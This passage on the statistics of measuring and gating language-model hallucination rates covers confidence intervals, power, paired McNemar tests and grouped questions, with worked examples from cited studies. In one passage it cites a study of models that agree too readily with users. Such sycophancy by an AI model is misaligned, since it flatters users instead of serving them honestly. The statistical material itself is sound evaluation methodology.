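Online adjustment needs no weights. The system receives feedback on each released answer, then raises the cut-off slightly after an error and lowers it slightly otherwise. Over a long period, this can keep errors near a target rate. But in the version Kotte tested, a withheld answer counts as no error, so the method controls wrong answers as a share of all questions, as Chen and Li's does. If the system answers half of the questions and 10% of all questions end in a wrong released answer, 20% of the released answers are wrong.

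Kotte reports that online adjustment also missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, at every step size tried. This is weak evidence about the method, because the printed formula appears to have the wrong sign and lowers the cut-off after an error. The results on 8 of the 16 transfers are consistent with a sign error, since the system withheld 10% of answers or fewer even though the average error among those it released was between 43% and 73%. But Kotte also reports that adjustment reduced misses from 15 of 25 to 1 for gradual drift within a dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the printed formula.

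Even a correct formula would run into a problem if the system got feedback only on the answers it released. After a shift, checking which scores are still reliable requires releasing answers at those scores, so users see any mistakes. If the threshold rises so high that the system releases nothing, it gets no more feedback that could show conditions have improved.

Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone cannot guarantee an error rate under arbitrary shift. The system has to decide whether to release an answer before anyone knows whether it is right, so an opponent who controls the shift can make the first released answer wrong. The error rate among released answers is then 100%, and only a system that never releases an answer can rule this out.

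Kotte concludes that a guarantee requires labels for withheld answers too, and built a monitor that releases answers only at cut-offs where all the labels so far, including those for withheld answers, indicate an error rate below the target. On the 16 transfers, the monitor never exceeded the target error rate, but only because it withheld every answer. On JSON extraction with a 10% target, it released 65% of the answers, and none of those were wrong.

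Labelling withheld answers solves the practical problem, because the system can learn that a range of scores is safe before it releases any answers in that range. The imagined opponent can still wait until the monitor begins to release answers and then make the first one wrong. The monitor guarantees an average over past questions at a given cut-off. If the questions change abruptly, earlier labels do not protect against the first errors.

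### Alarms and samples from deployment

Some monitoring works without labels. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 400 multiple-choice questions in which a shift began halfway. Alarms based on the model's confidence, or on how unusual the inputs were, detected nearly all changes of subject within a few dozen questions for the smaller model, but they almost never detected a change in how often each option was correct. An alarm based on how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of complete changes of that kind, after about 36 questions. It needs a fixed list of options, so it does not carry over directly to free-text answers.

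A team cannot tell from an alarm which cut-off is now safe. When Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter cut-off after each alarm, the share of streams that missed the 10% target on MMLU questions fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. In one setting the share rose from 20% to 38%, because the stricter cut-off reduced the number of answers released without making the remaining ones safer.

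The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the answers the system releases in deployment. The scan's arithmetic then applies to the real population. If a company draws 200 of last month's released answers at random and finds 12 errors, it can be 90% confident that at most 8.8% of that month's released answers were wrong. This method requires a random sample and correct labels, but no weights or assumptions about how the questions have changed. At two minutes per answer, the labelling takes less than seven hours.

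A gate that meets its target can still fail a check on a small sample. If the true error rate were 8%, a sample of 200 would contain 15 or more errors, and so fail the 10% target, in 64% of months. Repeated checks also make it more likely that a bad gate will pass at least once, so one pass after several failures is weak evidence that the gate meets the target. A gate with a true error rate just above 10% can pass each check up to one time in ten, so the chance of at least one undeserved pass in twelve monthly checks can reach 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

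If the check fails, the company can use the same labels to look for a stricter cut-off, because every answer a stricter cut-off accepts was already released. It should scan from strict to permissive, and each step will count only those of the 200 answers that its cut-off accepts. Saeed and colleagues recertified cut-offs on 160 labelled examples from each new setting. In one setting, this restored coverage to 45% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger, with error rates below 5%. In another, the smaller model's gate released 5 of 400 answers, 2 of them wrong, and the larger model's released 22 of 300, 6 of them wrong.

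The sample of released answers cannot justify a more permissive cut-off, because it contains none of the answers that the gate withheld. Justifying one also requires labels on withheld answers, which many organisations can get without extra work. If the system sends withheld answers to a person, that person's corrections show which of them were right. The company then only has to pay for labels on released answers, which nobody would otherwise check.

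## How many test questions a rate near ten per cent needs

Some working systems use thresholds based on far fewer labelled answers than the 200 in the monthly check above. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi, 2026) describes software that reads equipment manuals and writes the settings for industrial devices such as sensors and motor drives. A wrong setting can damage equipment, so a gate blocks any query that the manuals do not seem to answer. The confidence score is the relevance of the best-matching passage, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.72.

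Ganie and colleagues checked the gate on 33 queries, 28 that the manuals answered and 5 that they did not. Every answerable query scored at least 0.526 and every unanswerable one at most 0.061, so any cut-off between them would have sorted all 33 correctly. The actual cut-off of 0.72 was above that range, and the gate wrongly withheld one answerable query, which is a safer mistake than letting an unanswerable one through.

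Even a perfect result on 33 queries is weak evidence of a low error rate. If a gate makes mistakes at a true rate *p*, independently from one query to the next, it gets all *n* queries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 8.7%, this is 0.913³³, or about 5%. So at one-sided 95% confidence, 33 queries without a mistake leave open any true rate up to about 8.7%. For other sample sizes,

highest rate left open = 1 − ⁿ√0.05

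which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this "rule of three" to tests in which an AI model produces no harmful output, and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. By the same formula, a team needs 29 queries without a mistake to rule out a rate of 10%, and 299 to rule out 1%.

The 8.7% also combines two kinds of mistake. Only five of the queries tested whether the gate withholds what it should, and passing all five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. A gate that let through one unanswerable query in five would pass all five tests about a third of the time. The full system wrote no wrong setting to a device in 15 runs, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 18%. The true upper limit is probably higher because the runs were three repeats on each of five devices.

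When Ganie and colleagues ran the system on the real documentation of an industrial robot, including a 254-page manual, the gap between the two groups' scores shrank and ran only from 0.070 to 0.156. The threshold of 0.72 would have wrongly withheld five valid queries in a test of 12. A threshold of 0.113 gave the right decision on all 12, but they chose it after seeing the scores. Even if they had fixed it in advance, 12 correct decisions would be consistent with an error rate of up to 22%.

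### Three intervals for one error rate

Most tests find some errors, and then the sample gives both a lower and an upper limit for the true rate. The textbook method uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed rate as if it varied along a bell curve. If *e* is the observed error rate among *n* questions, the 95% confidence interval is

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*)

For 10 errors in 100 questions, the square root is 0.03 and the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%.

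With no errors in 33 answers, the square root in this formula is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 33 correct answers don't prove that the gate never fails. The formula calculates the sampling variation from the observed rate, when it depends on the true rate. If the true rate were 16.5%, the observed rate in samples of 100 would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A result of 10% would then be 1.75 standard deviations below the true rate, which is within the usual limit of 1.96, yet the normal interval around 10% excludes 16.5%.

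The Wilson interval corrects this by including every true rate from which the observed one is at most 1.96 standard deviations away, with the standard deviation calculated at that true rate. Solving for the two ends gives

(*e* + *z*² / (2*n*) ± *z* × √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *n* + *z*² / (4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*² / *n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 10 errors in 100, the result is 5.5% to 17.4%. For none in 33, it is 0% to 10.4%. (The earlier limit of 8.7% is lower because it is one-sided and uses the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end.)

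The Clopper-Pearson interval is the two-sided form of the exact binomial bound used to certify thresholds. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The table shows all three for an observed rate of 10%.

| Questions | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 500 | 7.4% to 12.6% | 7.7% to 12.9% | 7.5% to 13.0% |
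| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 8.3% to 12.0% | 8.2% to 12.0% |

With 1,000 questions, the method used to calculate the confidence interval hardly matters. With 100, it moves the ends of the interval by more than a point, but the interval's width is the bigger problem, because a system with an observed rate of 10% could have a true rate as low as 6% or as high as 17%. The width shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. A team needs about 380 questions to measure a rate near 10% to within 3 points either way, and about 3,460 to measure it to within 1 point.

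### How often the intervals contain the true rate

In practice, nobody knows the true rate, so nobody can check whether a given interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, therefore simulated tests with known true accuracies, drawing 100 of them at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all, and they repeated the whole experiment five times. They calculated intervals for every test and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

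With 100 questions, normal intervals with a stated level of 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse in smaller samples. Wilson intervals came close to the stated level at every sample size, as did Bayesian intervals that start from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely. Clopper-Pearson intervals are guaranteed to reach the stated level but usually exceed it, so they are wider than necessary. Their guarantee makes them suitable for a promise to a customer or regulator, but Wilson intervals are better for describing a result.

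The 92.5% is an average over all true rates. The normal interval's coverage can be higher or lower than that at individual rates, including those near 10%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with 100 observations the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%.

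The jump occurs because errors come in whole numbers. Six errors in 100 give a normal interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes a true rate of 10.6% but not one of 10.7%. At either rate, about 4.5% of samples have exactly six errors. A larger sample does not remove these jumps. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that the share of intervals containing the true rate rises to 94.5% with 591 observations and falls to 79.2% with 592, because from 592 observations on, a sample with a single error gives an interval that ends just below 0.5%.

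Many textbooks allow the normal interval if the expected number of cases of each outcome is at least five, or ten. A test of 100 questions at a true rate of 10.7% meets the stricter rule, yet the interval's coverage still falls to 91.1%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a closely related Bayesian one for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples they recommend a simpler method that adds two errors and two correct answers to the data and applies the normal formula to the new totals. With this method, 10 errors in 100 become 12 in 104, which gives an interval of 5.4% to 17.7%.

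Bootstrap intervals, which researchers compute by resampling their existing answers thousands of times, also performed poorly in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using them for tests with fewer than 100 items. His software for analysing such tests reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would not analyse the device test's five unanswerable queries on their own. Arawjo also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

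### Testing a fall from 12% to 8%

Suppose a vendor says that a new version of a system has cut hallucinations from 12% to 8% of answers. (These rates, and all others in the rest of the section that have no named source, are invented.) The two-proportion z-test measures how surprising such a gap would be if the two versions had the same true rate. It starts from the pooled rate *ē*, which is all the errors divided by all the answers. For two tests of *n* questions each,

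*z* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / √(*ē*(1 − *ē*) × 2 / *n*)

With 200 questions per version, the two versions make 24 and 16 errors, so the pooled rate is 40 / 400 = 10%. The denominator is √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03, and *z* is 0.04 / 0.03 = 1.33. On a bell curve, a value at least this far from zero in either direction has a probability of 0.18, which is the p-value. Two identical versions would therefore differ by 4 points or more in nearly one comparison out of five.

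The confidence interval for the fall uses the two rates separately:

(*e*₁ − *e*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) / *n* + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂) / *n*)

| Questions per version | Errors, old and new | *z* | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 and 8 | 0.94 | 0.35 | −4.3 to 12.3 |
| 200 | 24 and 16 | 1.33 | 0.18 | −1.9 to 9.9 |
| 500 | 60 and 40 | 2.11 | 0.035 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
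| 1,000 | 120 and 80 | 2.98 | 0.003 | 1.4 to 6.6 |

With 500 questions per version, the vendor could truthfully say that the fall is significant at the usual 5% level. The last column is useful to a buyer because it shows that the data fit a fall of 0.3 points, which no user would notice, about as well as they fit one of 7.7. The p-value of 0.035 is calculated on the assumption that the versions are equally good, so it is not the probability that they are. That probability also depends on how plausible an improvement was before the test.

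Bowyer and colleagues found that this interval for a difference, like the normal interval for one rate, is too narrow in small samples. Newcombe's method, which combines two Wilson intervals, does better. At 500 questions per version, it gives an interval of 0.3 to 7.8 points, almost the same as the simple formula gives, so the simple formula is good enough at this size.

People often skip the test and instead check whether the two intervals overlap, which Arawjo lists among the common mistakes. With 500 questions per version, the Wilson intervals are 9.4% to 15.1% for the old version and 5.9% to 10.7% for the new one. They overlap by more than a percentage point, although the difference is significant. The check is too strict because it allows for both rates being far off in opposite directions at once, which rarely happens by chance.

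The test assumes that each version answered a separate random sample of unrelated questions and that the grader marked every answer correctly. If both versions answer the same questions, a paired test usually needs fewer questions. Questions that come in related groups provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions.

### The sample size for a useful test

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. If the true rates are 12% and 8%, a test with 200 questions per version has a power of about 27%, and one with 500 about 56%, little better than tossing a coin. Researchers commonly plan for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this requires roughly

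*n* = 7.85 × (*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) + *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)) / (*e*₁ − *e*₂)²

questions per version, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are now the true rates and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the second number being the one that corresponds to 80% power. For a fall from 12% to 8%, this is 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 880. The table uses a slightly more exact version with the pooled rate, which makes a difference of a few questions at most in the first two rows. The last column assumes two minutes of labelling per answer.

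| True fall | Questions per version for 80% power | Labelling time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | about 435 | 29 hours |
| 12% to 8% | about 880 | 59 hours |
| 10% to 8% | about 3,200 | 213 hours |
| 10% to 9% | about 13,500 | 900 hours |

Halving the difference a test must detect roughly quadruples the number of questions it needs. A team can therefore confirm within a week that a new version makes half as many errors, but checking a fall of one percentage point would take one person almost half a year of working days.

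A test that is too small also exaggerates the improvements it detects. With 200 questions per version and rates near 10%, the observed fall must be at least about 5.9 percentage points to be significant. If the true fall is 4 points, every significant result will overstate it by about 47% or more. A vendor that runs many small tests and publishes only the significant results will publish inflated improvements, even if it ran each test honestly.

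Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight test suites for AI models, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful output. Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of test items from the suites. If a new model halved a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight suites would have enough power to detect it. If the rate started at 1%, none would, and the best suite would have a 59% chance of detecting the halving. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would have a 23% chance.

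But Kaur also points out that comparing two models is harder than setting a limit for one. If a model produced no harmful output on the 520 requests, we could say with one-sided 95% confidence that its rate of harmful output on requests of that kind is below 0.57%. The same test set can therefore be large enough to show that a rate is below 1% but much too small to show that it has halved. For hallucinations, a company may need only a few hundred questions to check that a system stays under a fixed limit, but it would need thousands to rank two similar systems.

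*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 200 cases per group gave 80% power to detect effects of at least 0.28 on Cohen's *h*, a scale that adjusts for the fact that rates near 0% and 100% vary less from sample to sample. The study is about models that agree too readily with users, but the calculation works for any rate. From a hallucination rate of 10%, an effect of 0.28 is a fall to about 3.3% or a rise to about 20%, so a test of that size could miss smaller changes.

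A rule of thumb about sample size may not hold at every rate, because the noise depends on the rate. *evalci* (2026), the paper accompanying a software library of the same name for comparing language models, warns that a two-point gap in accuracy on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. This is right for accuracies near 50%, where the difference between two tests of 3,000 questions each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. For accuracies near 90%, the margin is about 1.5 points, so the same gap would be significant.

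### When a test finds no significant difference

A vendor might also replace a model with a cheaper one and report "no significant change" in hallucinations. With 200 questions per version, this is weak evidence that the rate stayed the same. In the example above, the fall from 12% to 8% was not significant, and its interval ran from a rise of 1.9 points to a fall of 9.9. Even if both models made exactly 20 errors, the interval would extend 5.9 points in each direction, so the cheaper model could still be much worse.

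The study of agreeable models looked for a correlation across only six models and found no significant one (−0.16, p = 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.85 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction. The study calls the result inconclusive rather than evidence against the effect.

To support a claim that two models are equally good, a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference in error rate it will accept, then show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points in either direction. If both models have an observed error rate of exactly 10%, the interval fits once there are about 1,730 questions per model. The team should plan for considerably more, because two equally good models will rarely have the same observed rate, and any gap between them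 shifts the interval towards one edge of the margin.

### How a threshold reduces the sample

These sample sizes count the answers whose error rate is being measured, which are the accepted answers if the system has a confidence threshold. At the stricter cut-off in Kamath's experiment, the model had a precision of 90% but answered only 21% of the questions. A test of 1,000 questions at that coverage yields 210 accepted answers, about 21 of them wrong. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 6.6% to 14.8%, or a precision of 85% to 93%. Collecting 880 accepted answers would take about 4,200 questions.

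The normal approximation is least reliable when the sample is small and the error rate is low, as is the case for accepted answers. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, finds that researchers who report intervals for precision and recall often use unsuitable methods when the labelled set is small or performance is high. The device gate is an extreme case because it accepted 27 of the 33 queries and all 27 were valid. That result is still consistent with a true invalid rate of up to 10.5% among accepted queries.

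Error rates from two gated systems are also hard to compare, because each gate determines which answers are counted. Suppose an old version releases 600 of 1,000 answers with 72 errors (12%), and a new one releases 400 with 32 errors (8%). The fall has a p-value of about 0.04. However, a stricter cut-off on the old version might also have given 8%. Users may see a lower error rate either way, but the test cannot show that a better model caused it unless both versions release the same share of answers.

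### A significant fall that turns into a rise

A large sample reduces chance variation, but it does not make the test questions resemble the ones that users ask. Suppose a new version has fewer errors on easy questions, where its rate falls from 5% to 1%, and more on hard ones, where it rises from 30% to 34%. The vendor tests both versions on 2,000 questions each, 80% of them easy:

old version: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

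new version: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 34% = 7.6%

That is 200 errors against 152. The pooled rate is 8.8%, *z* is 2.68 and the p-value is about 0.007. By the usual standards this is good evidence of an improvement, and the improvement is real on the vendor's mix of questions.

Now a customer whose questions are only 30% easy adopts the new version:

old version: 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.5%

new version: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 34% = 24.1%

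For this customer, the upgrade adds 1.6 errors per 100 answers. The two calculations differ only in the share of easy questions. If that share is *s*, the upgrade changes the error rate by 4 − 8*s* percentage points, so it helps customers when more than half their questions are easy and hurts them when less than half are. A test with 200,000 questions in the vendor's mix would give a far smaller p-value, but it would still show an improvement that this customer would not get.

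The customer might not notice the deterioration either. In a test of 2,000 questions per version, drawn from the customer's own mix, a rise from 22.5% to 24.1% has a p-value of 0.23. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 11,000 questions per version.

Statisticians have long distinguished a result for one set of questions from a claim about a wider population, and the American standards agency NIST now asks evaluators of AI systems to state which they mean. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, calls accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the larger universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark includes, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The intervals in this section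 all apply to the larger universe of similar questions, but the customer's questions lie outside it.

Kaur makes the same point about harmful output. Even a test without a single failure sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless we assume something about how the two sets of inputs are related. If the customer can assume that only the mix of questions differs, reweighting the vendor's results gives an estimate, provided that the vendor publishes the errors for each kind of question separately:

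| Kind of question | Questions per version | Errors, old and new | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,600 | 80 and 16 | below 0.001 |
| Hard | 400 | 120 and 136 | 0.23 |

With the customer's weights, the estimated change is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 4 = +1.6 points, which is correct. But the estimate depends mostly on the 400 hard questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 6.1. The customer would learn that the advertised improvement may not apply, but not whether the upgrade does harm. The vendor would have needed about 2,130 hard questions per version, more than the whole original test, to detect the rise from 30% to 34% on those questions with 80% power.

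## Two systems compared on the same questions

A vendor that compares two versions of a system usually gives both the same questions. The two-proportion test is then the wrong tool, because it assumes the two sets of answers are independent random samples. Some questions are hard for both versions, and a test set with many such questions raises both error rates without changing the gap. The test counts this shared variation as noise in the gap, so it often misses improvements that the data could show.

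*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each question. When every answer is either right or wrong, this leads to McNemar's test.

### McNemar's test

In the earlier hypothetical example, errors fell from 24 to 16 in 200 questions, with a p-value of 0.18 when each version answered a different set of questions. Suppose instead that both versions answered the same 200 questions, 14 of which both got wrong.

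| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 174 | 2 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 14 |

The old version made 14 + 10 errors and the new one 14 + 2. The 14 shared errors cancel, so the whole fall of 8 comes from the 12 questions on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that 12 tosses split 10 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

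p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 158 / 4,096 = 0.039

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get no tails, one tail and two tails. The same error rates that gave 0.18 are now significant at the 5% level.

This is the exact form of the test. Many researchers use an approximation, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives with a continuity correction (the −1 in the formula). If *b* disagreements favour one system and *c* the other,

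χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here χ² is 49 / 12 = 4.08, and the p-value is 0.043. The choice of which form of the test to use rarely matters, but *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports a case where it did. Two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. The p-value was 0.049 with an approximate test and 0.054 with the exact one.

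The gain from pairing depends on how many mistakes the systems share. If the two versions in the example erred independently, both would get only about 2 questions wrong (200 × 0.12 × 0.08). One version alone would be wrong on 22 questions and the other alone on 14, and the p-value without the continuity correction would be 0.18 again.

A small p-value from McNemar's test can go with a large improvement or a tiny one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes 8 errors and introduces 1. Its p-value is also 0.039, but the gain in accuracy is 35 points, compared with 4 here. A confidence interval shows the difference. The standard error of a paired difference over *n* questions is

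√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

which is 1.7 points in the example. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points, whereas the unpaired formula gave −1.9 to 9.9.

A buyer who sees only the two error rates cannot do this calculation. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

Pairing also reduces the number of questions a team needs. For 80% power, the earlier formula becomes

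*n* = 7.85 × (share of disagreements − fall²) / fall²

If the two versions disagree on 6% of questions and the rate falls by 4 points, this gives about 290 questions for both versions to answer, instead of 880 for each. Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15, ranging from 1.33 to 5.39. A team has to guess the share of disagreements before the test, so it should plan for more of them than it hopes for.

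### HalluClean on five tasks

*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses McNemar tests to compare two ways of detecting hallucinations with GPT-3.5-turbo. In the paper's method, the model plans how to check a text, follows the plan and then decides whether the text contains a hallucination. In the baseline, the model is asked directly. Depending on the task, a hallucination is an unsupported or false claim, an unanswerable mathematics problem or a contradiction between two texts. Half the items in each task contain one.

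| Task | Items | Accuracy, baseline and HalluClean | Only HalluClean right | Only baseline right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 400 | 59.3% and 66.5% | 112 | 83 | 0.045 |
| Dialogue | 400 | 66.0% and 69.3% | 84 | 71 | 0.335 |
| Summaries | 400 | 55.8% and 69.2% | 94 | 40 | below 0.001 |
| Mathematics problems | 400 | 59.5% and 81.5% | 121 | 33 | below 0.001 |
| Self-contradiction | 300 | 64.0% and 87.0% | 89 | 20 | below 0.001 |
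| All | 1,900 | | 500 | 247 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

For question answering, χ² is 28² / 195 = 4.02, which gives the p-value of 0.045. Pairing did not help here, because both methods were right on 154 items, slightly fewer than the 158 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. The two-proportion test gives a slightly lower p-value of 0.034.

### Correcting for several tests

Zhao and Zhang ran five tests, one for each task. If HalluClean were no better than the baseline on any task, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The Holm correction limits this chance to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 / 5, the second with 0.05 / 4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

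The results for mathematics, self-contradiction and summaries pass easily. Question answering has the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.045, which is above its threshold of 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, so it fails. HalluClean may still be better at question answering, but this test is weak evidence for it.

The same problem affects rankings, because the number of pairs to test grows quickly with the number of models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. Without a correction, 19% of simulations produced at least one false difference. With the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, 4% did. Among six real models on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards.

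A correction for multiple testing works only if it includes every test that someone might have reported. The *evalci* software applies the correction to all pairs of models, so users cannot leave out unfavourable comparisons. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) corrects its results twice, first over the 28 tests in its written plan and then over all 40 tests.

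### What the pooled result hides

The pooled p-value of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ is strong evidence that HalluClean beats the baseline on this mix of tasks. But 211 of its net gain of 253 correct decisions come from summaries, mathematics and self-contradiction. If it had made no difference on question answering and dialogue, the pooled p-value would still be about 10⁻¹⁴. HalluClean was right in 82% of its disagreements with the baseline on self-contradiction and 54% on dialogue, so the dialogue row is the relevant one for a company that wants to check a chatbot's conversations.

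Zhao and Zhang also tested significance only against the direct baseline. ChatProtect, an older method they ran on the same model, matched HalluClean on dialogue and was 10 items behind on question answering. That 10-item lead would be significant only if the two methods disagreed on 20 items or fewer.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed hallucinations from false alarms. The counts for question answering follow from the published accuracy and F1 scores. The baseline caught 41 of the 200 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4 of the 200 correct answers. HalluClean caught 141 and wrongly flagged 75. Because half the answers in the test set are hallucinated, HalluClean's accuracy is 7 points higher. If 10% of answers were hallucinated, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give the baseline an accuracy of 90% and HalluClean 63%, and the precision of their flags would be 53% and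 17%. HalluClean is more accurate than the baseline only when more than about 42% of answers are hallucinated. It raised more false alarms than the baseline on every task except mathematics.

### Questions that come in groups

The tests so far assume that each question provides separate evidence. Many hallucination tests ask several questions about one document, and if a system misreads the document, it may get most of them wrong. The design effect measures how much information this costs. With *m* questions in each group and a correlation *ρ* between the results of two questions in the same group,

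design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If 500 questions come in groups of ten, with an invented *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The questions then carry as much information as 500 / 2.8, or about 180, unrelated ones. In the earlier unpaired comparison of 12% with 8%, *z* falls from 2.11 to 2.11 / √2.8 = 1.26, and the p-value rises from 0.035 to about 0.21.

A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without accounting for groups of related questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That is a design effect of 3.5 and implies a *ρ* of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones.

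*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A team that ignored a design effect of 2.8 would make its standard errors 40% too small.

In a paired comparison, McNemar's test can mislead when the disagreements between the two systems come in groups. Suppose the 200 questions in the McNemar example are about 20 documents, with ten questions each. The new version fixes five errors in each of two documents and introduces one error in each of two others. The test still gives a p-value of 0.039, because it treats the 12 disagreements as independent. But two documents improved and two got worse, which is little evidence of a general improvement.

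Miller's standard error for this case adds up the changes within each group before squaring them. If *D* is the number of fixes minus new errors in a group, and *d* is the average change per question,

standard error = √(Σ (*D* − *m*·*d*)²) / *n*

The average change is 8 / 200 = 0.04, so *m*·*d* is 0.4. The two improved documents contribute 4.6² each, the two worse ones 1.4² each, and the other sixteen 0.4² each, for a total of 48.8. The standard error is √48.8 / 200, or 3.5 points, so the confidence interval runs from a rise of 2.8 points to a fall of 10.8 points. If the 12 changes were in 12 different documents, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the interval would exclude zero.

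*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores 635 rules that belong to a smaller number of scenarios. Its margin of error for a single pass rate, which accounts for this grouping, is 15 to 25 points either way. If the rules were independent, the margin would be at most 4 points. However, its McNemar tests treat the rules as independent. The largest gain, 24.3 points for GPT-5.3-chat, would probably stay significant if the tests accounted for the grouping, but the smaller significant differences might not.

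Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as groups of about 859 questions each. For two models that were 6.6 points apart, *ρ* was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. The number of questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. This adjustment is right for a claim about subjects in general. A buyer who cares only about these 14 subjects, in these proportions, does not need it, because the subjects are then not a sample from a larger set.

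### Several answers to one question

Language models can answer the same question differently each time. In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Claude Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11. A McNemar table comparing the two runs would show seven disagreements, even though both runs came from the same model.

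*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Pairing reduces data noise. To reduce prediction noise, Miller recommends asking each question several times and using the average as that question's score. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the data noise remains. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, using the probability the model assigns to the right option as the score removes prediction noise altogether.

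Asking a question again usually adds less information than asking a new one. If a vendor asks 200 questions five times each and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.8 (an invented figure), the design effect is 4.2, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 240 independent ones. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, handles this correctly by running 60 tasks three times each and treating the results as 60 groups instead of 180 separate items.

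Miller's planning example should give about 730 questions, not 969, for detecting a 3-point gap between two models. He assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores and says pairing then cuts the variance by a third, but that correlation cuts it by half. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions still holds, because the example leaves out prediction noise. With one sampled answer per question, including that noise would make the number several times higher.

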